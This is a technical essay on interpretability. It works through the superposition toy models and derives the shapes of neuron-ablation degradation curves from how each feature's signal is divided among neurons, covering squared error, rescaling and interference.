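# What superposition theory predicts about the shape of ablation degradation

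## Superposition, ablation and the claim that damage is gradual

Superposition occurs when a layer of an artificial neural network represents more features than it has neurons. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation, and a layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a vertical edge in an image or the mention of a particular person in a text. Researchers who study the insides of trained networks took up the idea because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if there were too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

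Superposition alone does not imply that a trained network's performance will fall gradually as more of its neurons are deleted. People often expect a gradual decline, on the reasoning that each deletion harms many features slightly and destroys none. This is plausible and may often be right.

### Features as directions

The activations of a layer with m neurons are m numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in m-dimensional space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in that space. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the layer's activations are the sum x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … over all the features present. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words. If you take the list for "king", subtract the list for "man" and add the list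 for "woman", the result is close to the list for "queen", so gender behaves like a direction in that space. The network may need a complicated calculation to detect a feature, but the step from feature strengths to activations has to be a weighted sum.

There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property a human could understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They write with the third in mind but say they are not attached to it. This is not a problem in a toy model, because the experimenter chooses the features, but it is in trained networks, where nobody has a list of features to check against.

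The effect of deleting neurons on a feature depends on how the feature's direction lies relative to them. At one extreme, the direction has a single nonzero coordinate, so one neuron carries the whole feature. If that neuron carries nothing else, it is called a dedicated neuron. At the other extreme, called a spread code, the direction has many small coordinates, so many neurons each carry a small share of the feature. Many layers apply a nonlinear activation function to each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align features with neurons but does not guarantee it.

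### The toy model

To find out whether a network would store more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into m hidden neurons, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

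h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights whose n columns are the feature directions W_i. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature out along the direction in which it wrote it. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants, and ReLU is the function that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts W and b to make a weighted squared error small:

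L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

The outer sum runs over inputs and the inner sum over features. I_i is the importance of feature i, a number the experimenter sets higher for features that matter more to a task.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i is the dot product of W_i with h, which splits into two parts:

W_i · h = |W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j

The first part is the feature's own signal. The second is interference, the false signal that other active features add because their directions overlap with W_i. Interference vanishes when all the directions are orthogonal (at right angles to each other). But m dimensions can hold at most m orthogonal directions, so if a network represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a recent survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a definition that also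 requires a single decoder to be able to read each feature back to within a stated error, so directions that overlap too much for this do not qualify.

The smallest instructive case has five features of differing importance and two hidden neurons. When every feature is present in every input, the trained network gives the two most important features orthogonal directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four features, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. This depends on the ReLU, because a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

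### Why sparse features can share

Overlap causes error only when an overlapping feature is present. Shi and colleagues analyze the simplest case, two features sharing a single neuron. Each feature is either 0 or 1, independently, and is 1 with probability q (which is 1 − S in the notation above). The neuron's activation is the first feature minus the second. One ReLU reads off the positive part and another reads off the negative part. This recovers both features correctly unless both are present, in which case they cancel, leaving an activation of zero. That happens with probability q², and since both features are then wrong, the expected squared error is 2q². The alternative is to give the neuron to one feature and always report the other as absent, which has an expected squared error of q. Sharing is therefore better whenever q is below one half. For features present in 1% of inputs, these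 formulas give an error of 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference.

A purely linear readout gets no such benefit. In the same example, it explains at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features become.

The same pattern holds for three features in two dimensions, at 120 degrees to each other. A feature that is present alone produces negative interference in the readouts of the other two, which the ReLU sets to zero, so recovery is exact. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from an input with no features. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive interference too, by pushing it below zero. A space with m dimensions has at most m exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of *almost* orthogonal ones can grow exponentially with m, so many features can coexist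 with only slight overlaps.

The total interference on an input depends more on the number of active features, a, than on the number stored. Elhage and colleagues study a version with 400 features and 30 hidden neurons. At 99% sparsity, an average input would have only four active features (400 × 0.01), and the other 396 would contribute nothing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions of their own. A layer could well contain both kinds, and they may not respond to damage in the same way.

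### Ablation and the degradation curve

Ablation, or deletion, is the removal of a neuron's contribution from a trained network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it as the simplest intervention on a neural network and compare it to brain lesion studies in neuroscience. In practice, the experimenter overwrites the neuron's activation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three replacement values: zero, the neuron's mean activation over a body of text, and its activation on a different input. The paper calls the use of the third value counterfactual ablation and prefers it because the other two can put the network into states unlike any that occur in ordinary use. Zero is the easiest value to reason about because it removes one coordinate from h. Below, "ablation" means replacement by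 zero unless another value is named.

Targeted ablation removes particular neurons to test a guess about their role, while random ablation tests a general property of the network, such as whether damage is gradual. Millière and Buckner trace the phrase "graceful degradation" to experiments in the 1980s, in which networks tended to decline gradually when units were randomly disabled. The usual explanation at the time was that the networks used distributed representations. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes two ideas covered by that term, one of which is superposition.

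A degradation curve plots the results of such an experiment, with performance on the vertical axis and p, the fraction of the layer's neurons deleted, on the horizontal axis. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) plotted image classifiers' accuracy against the number of deleted units, on the reasoning that a network that depends on few directions should lose accuracy quickly. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, plot test accuracy against the fraction of neurons deleted at random and use the normalised area under the curve to measure a network's tolerance to deletion.

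The choice of measure and the use of averaging both affect the shape of an ablation curve, whatever theory is being tested. Accuracy changes only when the network's answer on some input flips from right to wrong, whereas the loss, a continuous measure of error, also reflects smaller shifts. A published curve usually averages over many inputs, and often over several random choices of neurons. This average can decline gradually even if the network fails abruptly on every input, as long as it fails on different inputs at different points in the ablation.

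A theory that predicts only "gradual" damage also leaves the shape of the degradation curve mostly open. It rules out a collapse at the first few deletions, but it is compatible with a straight line, a steep early fall that levels off, and arguably a long flat stretch before the decline begins.

### The argument, at its strongest

The argument for gradual damage starts from the fact that a layer in superposition has more features than neurons, so it can't give each feature its own neuron. Instead, each feature is a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many features. Deleting one neuron therefore removes only a small part of each pattern it belongs to, which slightly weakens the feature's readout and slightly changes the interference in it. A network in superposition already operates with interference on most inputs, and its biases and nonlinearities serve partly to filter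 out small errors. One more small error should make little difference, and each further deletion adds another of about the same size, so the degradation curve should have no sudden drops. In a layer of dedicated neurons, each deletion would instead remove one feature completely and leave the others intact.

Much of this argument is sound. The point about filtering is particularly important because it gives a reason to expect tolerance beyond the fact that the damage is divided. But "each feature is a pattern over many neurons" doesn't follow from "each neuron takes part in many features". In the two-feature example, a single neuron carries both features in superposition, so deleting it destroys both.

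A network can also spread features over neurons without being in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features, each aligned with its own neuron, and then rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features and each feature uses both neurons, but the directions are still orthogonal and there are no more features than dimensions, so the network is not in superposition. Spreading a feature over neurons and packing many features into a layer are therefore separate properties, and they may even compete. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) suggests that this could happen under dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step. If dropout forces a feature to occupy several neurons as a safeguard, that feature uses up capacity that others could have had. The paper offers this as an interpretation rather than an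 established result, but it is enough to show that the argument needs a spread code as a separate premise.

### A rival source of smooth curves

Performance could also fall gradually without superposition if the network uses many independent heuristics. A heuristic is a simple rule that favours certain answers when the input fits a certain pattern. Here, heuristics are independent if each has its own units and the network either adds up their outputs or uses them as alternatives.

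For example, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model answers the prompt "226 − 68 =". The prompt satisfies the rules of several neurons, including one that promotes answers between 150 and 180. Each of these neurons slightly raises the logit of 158, the score from which the model computes that answer's probability, and together these increases make 158 the output.

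When we delete such neurons one at a time, each deletion removes one small contribution to the right answer and leaves the others unchanged. The model still answers some prompts correctly after many deletions because they had more support than they needed, but it fails early on prompts that were close to the margin. Accuracy over a large set of prompts could therefore decline smoothly. This could happen even if each rule had its own neuron and no two features shared one, which is the arrangement that the argument from superposition presents as the opposite case.

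The informal argument is too vague to settle whether the two mechanisms produce the same curve, so the curve that superposition predicts has to be calculated before it can be compared with the one that independent heuristics would give. The calculation starts with how the loss from deleting a single neuron is divided among the features, which depends on how evenly each feature's direction is spread over the neurons. It then has to account for accumulation, because the damage from deleting many neurons may differ from the damage of deleting one multiplied by their number. Finally, it has to include the readout. With a threshold, or a rule that picks the largest logit, the output can stay correct for a long time while the signal steadily declines, and then become wrong after a little more loss.

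## How the damage from one deleted neuron is divided among features

The toy model's outputs depend on its weights W only through WᵀW, a table with one row and one column for each feature. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product W_i · W_j. The diagonal entries are the features' own signals, and the others are the interference between pairs of features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats these entries as the effective weights from one feature to another, although the network stores only the smaller table W.

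Deleting a neuron changes WᵀW in a simple way. Let W_ki be the weight of feature i on neuron k. Written out neuron by neuron, each entry is a sum with m terms:

(WᵀW)_ij = W_1i W_1j + W_2i W_2j + … + W_mi W_mj

Setting neuron k to zero subtracts W_ki W_kj from each entry (i, j) of WᵀW. Feature i therefore loses W_ki² of its own signal, and its interference with feature j changes by W_ki W_kj. A square is never negative, so in this model a deletion can't strengthen a feature's own signal. But W_ki W_kj can have either sign, so a deletion may increase, reduce or reverse the interference between two features.

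The features' losses add up to W_k1² + W_k2² + … + W_kn², the squared norm of the neuron's weights. If this sum is 4, the deletion removes four features' worth of signal. Four features could each lose all of their signal, or 400 could each lose one hundredth of it.

Adding up again over all the neurons gives the total signal in the layer. Elhage and colleagues use this total as a rough count of the features a network has learned, because |W_i|² is close to 1 for a feature the network represents and close to 0 for one it ignores. Each feature's signal divides exactly among the neurons, so the losses from deleting each neuron in turn (and restoring it before the next) add up to the total. In a layer of m neurons, the average deletion therefore removes 1/m of the total, however the features are encoded. Superposition only changes how many features that fraction is equivalent to. If 30 neurons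 hold 60 features of length 1, the average deletion removes as much signal as two features carry, compared with one feature if each neuron is dedicated to a single feature.

### Dedicated neurons and even shares

If a layer of 100 neurons represents 100 features as vectors of length 1, each on its own neuron, deleting one neuron destroys one feature and leaves the other 99 intact. The deletion does not change the interference between features, because no two features share a neuron.

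The second code stores 400 features in the same 100 neurons. Each feature has a weight of +1/10 or −1/10 on every neuron, so every neuron carries 1/100 of every feature. Each feature's effective neuron count, which measures how many neurons it is spread over, is 100 here and 1 in the first code. Deleting one neuron leaves each feature with 0.99 of its signal. The total loss is 400 × 1/100, or four features' worth, which is again 1% of what the layer stores.

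This second code fits the informal argument. Deleting a neuron removes 0.01 of each feature's signal, and it also changes the interference between every pair of features by 0.01, up or down. When four features are active at full strength, the other three can together shift a feature's readout by as much as 0.03, which is more than the signal it loses. Both changes are small compared with the interference that was already there. If the signs of the weights are random, two features typically overlap by about 0.1, and three active features typically produce interference of about 0.17.

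### The pentagon and the antipodal pair

With fewer neurons, a code in superposition can't spread its features this thinly. The five-feature pentagon described earlier has only two. Suppose that each feature has length 1, the first lies along the axis of neuron 1, and the others follow at steps of 72 degrees. The signals in this table are calculated for that slightly idealised shape. Elhage and colleagues report that trained pentagons deviate from unit length, because the network uses a small negative bias to cut off positive interference and adjusts its weights to compensate.

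| Feature | Weight on neuron 1 | Weight on neuron 2 | Signal left without neuron 1 | Signal left without neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Deleting either neuron removes 2.5 features' worth of signal, half of the total, but the loss is spread very unevenly across features. Deleting neuron 2 leaves feature 1 intact, while features 2 and 5 each lose 90% of their signal.

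The retained signal also does not measure all of the damage. Without neuron 2, features 2 and 5 both have a weight of 0.31 on the only neuron left, so no later layer can tell them apart. The same is true of features 3 and 4, which share a weight of −0.81, even though each retains 0.65 of its signal. Before the deletion, the interference between features 2 and 5 was −0.81, and the ReLU removed it. Afterwards the interference is +0.10, equal to each feature's own signal. Feature 1 has lost none of its signal, but it is also harder to identify, because at a strength of 0.31 it produces the same activation as feature 2 at full strength.

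In the extreme case, the earlier example of two features on a single neuron, deleting that neuron destroys both features. Their weights are W = [1, −1], so they point in opposite directions, which makes them an antipodal pair.

This arrangement is common in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, which they call its dimensionality:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

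Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D = 1/2. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden neurons, dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an antipodal pair and 2/5 for a pentagon. Over a wide range of sparsity, the networks tended to form antipodal pairs. They also placed different shapes in orthogonal subspaces, for instance a triangle in two dimensions and an antipodal pair in a third, so that features in different shapes did not interfere.

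This matters for deletion because a shape could occupy neurons that no other shape uses. If each of 30 neurons held one antipodal pair, the layer would store 60 features, and deleting one neuron would destroy two of them and leave the other 58 unchanged. The damage would be all-or-nothing, as with dedicated neurons, but each deletion would destroy two features instead of one. Elhage and colleagues warn that such tidy geometry is probably in part peculiar to their model, so it would be a mistake to expect clean antipodal pairs in a large network.

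Which features form an antipodal pair may depend on how often they occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks tended to represent features that never occur together in opposite directions, and features that always occur together in orthogonal directions where possible. If this carries over to codes aligned with neurons, deleting one neuron would destroy two features that seldom appear in the same input, so the errors would fall on mostly different inputs.

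### Same superposition, different damage

Nothing in the toy model makes antipodal pairs line up with neurons. Its hidden layer is linear, so one can rotate all the feature directions together without changing any output. If O is a rotation, the new weights are OW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

because OᵀO is the identity. The rotated network gives the same answer to every input and has the same loss. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the layer has no privileged basis, meaning that its individual coordinates have no special status, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for layers that do have one. Their examples of layers without one are word embeddings and the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer language model adds its output.

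Deleting a neuron removes one coordinate, and rotating the features changes their coordinates, so the rotation affects how the damage is divided. Suppose 32 neurons represent 64 features as 32 antipodal pairs. If each pair sits on its own neuron, deleting one neuron destroys two features and leaves the other 62 intact. The features can also be rotated so that each has a weight of +1/√32 or −1/√32 on every neuron. Deleting one neuron then removes 1/32, or about 3%, of each feature's signal. The total loss is two features' worth in both cases, and the two networks have identical outputs before the deletion.

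The two codes can have the same average error. Suppose that one feature is active at full strength, that each feature is equally likely to be the active one, and that the bias is zero. In the aligned code, deleting a neuron causes a squared error of 1 if the active feature was one of the two on that neuron, and no error otherwise. The average is 2/64, or 1/32. In the rotated code, every input produces a squared error of (1/32)² in the active feature's output and in each of the 31 other outputs where the new interference is positive. These 32 errors also add up to 1/32. Spreading the damage reduces the average error only if something filters out small disturbances. For example, a bias of −1/32 would set all 31 false outputs to zero. The average error would then be about 1/256 in the rotated code, but would stay close to 1/32 in the aligned code.

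Deleting one neuron damages many features slightly only if each feature is spread across many neurons, and superposition alone does not guarantee that. Elhage and colleagues define a layer as being in superposition if WᵀW is not invertible, which means that no linear readout could recover every feature exactly. A rotation leaves WᵀW unchanged, so it can't create or remove superposition or change any feature's dimensionality. But it does change W, which determines how the features are spread across neurons. Olah calls a mere rotation of this kind a trivial sense of "distributed representation" and sets it aside because the geometry of the features stays the same. That is reasonable for studying what a layer represents, but the rotation determines which features lose their signal when a neuron is deleted.

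Some papers include spreading in the definition of superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) describes superposition as encoding more features than neurons by distributing the features over overlapping codes. Features in superposition are then distributed by definition, but the definition does not specify how thinly. The pentagon's features are distributed, yet deleting either neuron always removes at least 90% of one feature's signal, however the pentagon is rotated. (This too is a calculation. Each feature's loss depends on the angle between its direction and the deleted axis, and because the directions are 72 degrees apart, one always lies within 18 degrees of that axis.) A feature must be spread over at least 100 neurons to limit its loss from any single deletion to 1%.

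A code can be fragile even when every neuron helps represent every item. Olah discusses an example by Thorpe in which four neurons, each either on or off, represent sixteen coloured shapes, with one on-off pattern for each. Deleting a neuron leaves only eight patterns, so each shape becomes indistinguishable from the one whose pattern differed only in that neuron. In the code with 400 features and random signs, two features typically differ in sign on about half of the 100 neurons, so deleting one neuron could not make them indistinguishable.

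The informal argument is probably strongest for a large linear layer. If neither the starting weights nor the training procedure favours any direction, the final code will have a random orientation, and a random direction in a high-dimensional space is usually spread across many neurons. In a layer of 100 neurons, each neuron would carry an average of 1% of a feature's signal, and only two or three would carry more than 5%. This calculation does not depend on superposition, since it also holds for a layer that represents a single feature.

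Chance also affects which features a given deletion damages. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained toy models from different random starting weights and found that they arranged the same features differently. In a comparison by Olah, Turner and Conerly, two toy networks trained from different random seeds matched in the weights needed for the task but differed in their interference. Deleting neuron 7 could therefore have unrelated effects in two equally good networks, and an experiment on one would reveal little about neuron 7 in the other.

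### Why neurons with many features are weak evidence

Without a list of features, researchers can't inspect W directly in a trained network. They can see that many of its neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that this does not establish superposition, which remains a hypothesis about large language models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways polysemantic neurons can arise: orthogonal features that do not line up with the neurons, features that are not directions, and compositional representations. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can also result from noise or regularization (a training penalty that favours sparse solutions), even when the network has enough dimensions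 for its features.

Polysemanticity also doesn't show how thinly features are spread across neurons, which is what matters for deletion. Polysemanticity is a property of a row of W, which lists the features on one neuron, while spread is a property of a column, which lists the neurons that carry one feature.

### When the hidden layer has its own ReLU

A nonlinear function on the hidden layer ends the freedom to rotate. Elhage and colleagues study a second toy model with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as on the output:

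h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating W now generally changes the network's outputs, and training can favour some orientations over others.

The hidden ReLU also makes the effect of a deletion depend on the input. Deleting neuron k reduces the readout of feature i by W_ki h_k, where h_k is the neuron's activation on that input. If h_k is zero, the deletion changes nothing. A feature with a negative weight into the neuron can't activate it, and can only reduce the activation produced by other features. A single neuron therefore can no longer represent an antipodal pair. When only the second feature is present, the neuron outputs ReLU(−1) = 0, the same as for an empty input.

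Elhage and colleagues trained this model with ten features of falling importance and five hidden neurons. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and show the one with the lowest loss, though they say typical solutions were often similar. When each feature was present in at least half of the inputs, each of the five neurons was dedicated to a single feature. At frequencies between about 20% and 50%, the three most important features still had dedicated neurons, while the next three shared the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. As the features became rarer, the remaining dedicated neurons disappeared one after another. At 4% and below, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons.

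Calculations for idealised versions of these codes give quite different damage from one deletion:

- In the binary code, one feature turns on both neurons, another turns on only the first, and the third turns on only the second. Deleting the second neuron erases the third feature completely and makes the other two indistinguishable, so all three are casualties and none of the damage is slight.
- In the pair code, five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for ten features to have one each. Every neuron belongs to four pairs. If a feature's two weights are equal, a deletion halves four features and leaves six untouched. The total loss is again two features' worth.

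The pair code holds twice as many features as neurons, yet deleting any one neuron leaves most features unaffected. It is more spread out than a dedicated code but much less so than the even code with 100 neurons. Elhage and colleagues presume that with more features, greater sparsity would eventually lead to denser binary codes. They also describe a weakness of this model, which is that it does not need its hidden ReLU. If they give the hidden neurons a bias, training raises it until the neurons stay positive and behave linearly. Setting an activation to zero then removes a constant offset as well as the features' signals, so the readouts shift even when no features are active. Replacing the activation with the neuron's mean would avoid most of this shift.

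### A network that needs its neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a third model to compute absolute values, so that it would need its hidden ReLU. Each feature is now either zero or a random number between −1 and 1, and the correct output is its absolute value. The input and output weights are separate matrices. The direct solution uses two neurons for each feature, ReLU(x) for positive values and ReLU(−x) for negative ones, and adds their outputs. With three features and six neurons, the trained network learned this solution.

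Here a feature can abruptly lose half of its performance. Without the neuron for positive values, the network still gives the right answer for every negative value and outputs zero for every positive one. When performance is averaged over inputs, this looks the same as losing part of the signal on every input.

The network had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features in the direct solution. When features were present in 30% of inputs or more, every neuron was monosemantic, serving a single feature. At 3%, a few highly polysemantic neurons appeared, representing features of low importance. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. At frequencies between 30% and 0.1%, both kinds existed in the same layer, and the most important features tended to have neurons to themselves. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with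 smaller weights.

A single deletion in such a mixed layer could damage one important feature badly, or several unimportant ones, or one feature badly and a few others slightly. The conservation rule doesn't help much because, with separate input and output weights, a feature's loss is the product of two different numbers instead of a square. The loss can be negative, in which case the deletion strengthens the feature.

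Elhage and colleagues also found an arrangement in which the most harmful deletion need not remove any signal. In their simplified version, one neuron has input weights of 2 and −1/2 for two features and output weights of 1/2 and 2. The first feature therefore interferes heavily with the second feature's output, while the second barely disturbs the first. When the first feature is present, another neuron suppresses the second output, which turns harmful positive interference into negative interference that the output ReLU discards. If the suppressing neuron were deleted, the first feature at full strength would send a false signal of 2 × 2 = 4 to the second output, whose largest correct value is 1. This would happen even if the suppressing neuron carried no signal for either feature.

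### Small groups and single neurons in language models

Trained language models seem to contain both narrow and somewhat wider codes. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a feature from the activations of a limited number of neurons. In early layers, they looked for compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. Individual neurons responded to these phrases but also to many unrelated ones. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they checked.

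Using the same method, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that responded almost exclusively to one kind of text, such as French or code in the programming language Go. When they set some of these neurons to zero, the model's loss rose on the matching kind of text and hardly changed on the others, as one would expect from dedicated neurons. Deleting one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. They stress that they can't prove these neurons are dedicated, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

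Neither result measures how a feature's signal is divided among neurons. A sparse probe selects a few neurons that suffice to detect a feature, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss others that carry redundant information. The three neurons found for "social security" may therefore be part of a much larger group. If those three carried the whole feature in equal shares, deleting one would remove a third of its signal.

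## From single deletions to a full degradation curve

Each neuron contributes a separate term to a feature's readout, so deleting thirty neurons at once removes exactly as much of the feature's signal as the thirty individual deletions combined. Squared error and the typical size of the interference do not add up this way, so the shape of the curve depends on which of the three quantities an experimenter plots.

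The formulas and figures below are calculations for the toy model with a linear hidden layer, except where a named work is the source.

### The mean and scatter of the retained signal

Take a feature i of length 1. Neuron k carries a share s_k = W_ki² of its signal, and the shares add up to 1. Delete each neuron independently with probability p, leave the later readout as it was, and let z_k be 1 if neuron k survives and 0 if it does not. The retained signal is

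R = z_1 s_1 + z_2 s_2 + … + z_m s_m

Each z_k has mean 1 − p, so

mean of R = (1 − p)(s_1 + s_2 + … + s_m) = 1 − p

The mean retained signal is the same for a feature on a dedicated neuron, a corner of the pentagon and a feature with a hundred equal shares, because it does not depend on the individual shares. Plotting it against p therefore gives the same straight line for every code, with or without superposition.

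The codes differ in how far R scatters around this mean. Each z_k has variance p(1 − p), and the deletions are independent, so

variance of R = p(1 − p)(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_m²) = p(1 − p)/N

N is the effective neuron count, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Three equal shares give N = 3, but unequal shares can make N much smaller than the number of neurons involved. If one neuron carries half of a feature and fifty others carry 1% each, 51 neurons are involved but N is only about 3.9. A randomly oriented direction in a layer of 100 neurons has an N of about 34, because its squared coordinates are very uneven.

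If we delete half of the neurons, the dedicated code keeps about half of its features intact and loses the rest. When each feature is instead spread equally over a hundred neurons, the fraction of its signal that survives, R, has a standard deviation of 0.05, so about 95% of features keep between 0.4 and 0.6 of their signal.

Sager and colleagues prove an equivalent result for a network's score for the correct class, which they model as a sum of non-negative contributions from the neurons. The standard deviation of the surviving score, as a fraction of its mean, is √(p/((1 − p)N)), with N computed from the contributions. At p = 0.5 this is 100% for N = 1 and 10% for N = 100. They also derive an upper limit on the chance that the score falls far below its mean. With N = 100 and half of the neurons deleted, the limit for a shortfall of more than 30% is 11%. This is very cautious, since the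 exact chance is below 0.1% when the contributions are equal. Sager and colleagues say their proposition gives only the direction of the effect, and they leave its size to experiments. They compute the effective counts they report for whole layers from the norms of the neurons' outgoing weights, so these counts can't be used as N for a single feature.

In practice, experimenters usually delete a fixed number of neurons instead of tossing a coin for each. The mean stays at 1 − p, but the variance becomes

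p(1 − p)(1/N − 1/m) × m/(m − 1)

This is still p(1 − p) for a dedicated neuron, but it is zero for a feature spread evenly over the whole layer, because any 50 of 100 equal shares add up to exactly half.

### The squared-error curve

The signal error is 1 − R. Its expected square equals the square of its mean plus its variance:

expected squared signal error = p² + p(1 − p)/N

This quantity corresponds to a term in the toy model's loss. For a linear model, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as two kinds of term. The first, I_i(1 − |W_i|²)², measures how well the model represents feature i, which has importance I_i, and the second measures interference. Deletion replaces |W_i|² with R, so when I_i = 1, the formula gives the expected value of the first term.

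With N = 1 the p² terms cancel and the error is simply p, a straight line. With a very large N it is close to p², which starts flat and steepens. Every other case is a mixture of these two, as one can see by rearranging the formula:

p² + p(1 − p)/N = (1/N) p + (1 − 1/N) p²

The straight line gets a weight of 1/N and the parabola gets the rest. The slope at the first deletions is therefore 1/N.

| Fraction deleted, p | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 34 | N = 100 |
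|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.813 | 0.811 |

At p = 0.1 the dedicated code has about nine times the error of the most spread code. At p = 0.5 it has twice the error, and at p = 0.9 the two are nearly equal. Most of the change in shape comes from the first few neurons of spread. N = 34 and N = 100 give almost the same curve, so an experiment would need very little noise to tell them apart.

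The curve bends because the error is squared. The mean squared error is 0.01 if every feature loses a tenth of its signal, but 0.1 if a tenth of the features lose all of their signal and the rest lose none. The absolute error, 1 − R, has a mean of p in both cases. Averaging absolute errors would again give one straight line for all codes, so whether spread codes degrade more gently at first depends partly on the error measure.

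Averaging over features can also hide what kind of code a layer uses. The average curve depends on the average of 1/N, and features with few neurons dominate that average. If half of a layer's features have one dedicated neuron each and the other half are each spread equally over a hundred neurons, the average of 1/N is 0.505, so the layer's curve is almost identical to that of a layer in which every feature is spread equally over two neurons. Elhage and colleagues found monosemantic and highly polysemantic neurons side by side in their absolute-value networks, so such mixtures are a realistic possibility.

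*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) studies sets of models that perform about equally well, generated by randomly deleting weights from a trained model. For a linear model, it proves that the expected squared error after deletion equals the error of the original model with every weight multiplied by 1 − p, plus a scatter term proportional to p(1 − p). These two terms closely parallel p² and p(1 − p)/N above.

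### What a fixed readout contributes

Nearly all of the spread code's error comes from shrinkage. With N = 100 and half of the neurons deleted, the total error is 0.2525, of which 0.25 is due to shrinkage. Doubling the readout's output would remove almost all of the error.

The common form of dropout does this kind of rescaling during training. It divides the surviving activations by 1 − p, which keeps the mean of every weighted sum unchanged (*Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, 2015). If we apply the same rule to a deletion experiment, the expected squared signal error becomes p/((1 − p)N). For N = 100, the error is 0.01 at p = 0.5 and only 0.09 at p = 0.9, so the curve stays close to zero until very few neurons are left.

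For dedicated neurons, the same rescaling rule increases the error. At p = 0.5, a surviving feature reads as 2 instead of 1 and a deleted one still reads as 0, so the squared error is 1 in either case, compared with an average of 0.5 without rescaling. No rescaling factor can improve on the original readout when N = 1, because the surviving features were already correct.

The parabola therefore describes a spread code whose readout does not adjust to ablation. Shi and colleagues note more generally that what can be recovered from a layer depends on the decoder, as well as on the statistics of the features and the error tolerated. Many networks later divide a layer's activations by their overall size, which could undo part of the shrinkage. I expect a flatter curve than p² in such networks, provided the features are well spread.

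### Interference in a random code

After deletion, another feature j at full strength adds this interference to feature i's readout:

z_1 W_1i W_1j + z_2 W_2i W_2j + … + z_m W_mi W_mj

Suppose that every weight is +1/√m or −1/√m, with a random sign. Each surviving neuron then adds +1/m or −1/m with equal chance, and a deleted neuron adds nothing. On average (1 − p)m neurons survive, so the sum has mean zero and variance (1 − p)m × 1/m², which is (1 − p)/m. If a features are active, the other a − 1 contribute independently:

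variance of interference = (a − 1)(1 − p)/m

Deletion shrinks the interference as well as the signal, but more slowly. The signal falls in proportion to 1 − p, and the standard deviation of the interference only in proportion to √(1 − p). The ratio of signal to interference is

(1 − p) / √((a − 1)(1 − p)/m) = √((1 − p)m/(a − 1))

An intact random code with (1 − p)m neurons would have the same ratio. Deleting 90 of 100 neurons therefore leaves a layer that separates features about as well as one built with ten neurons, though its output is smaller in scale. With m = 100 and a = 5, the ratio is 5.0 before any deletion, 3.5 at p = 0.5 and 1.6 at p = 0.9.

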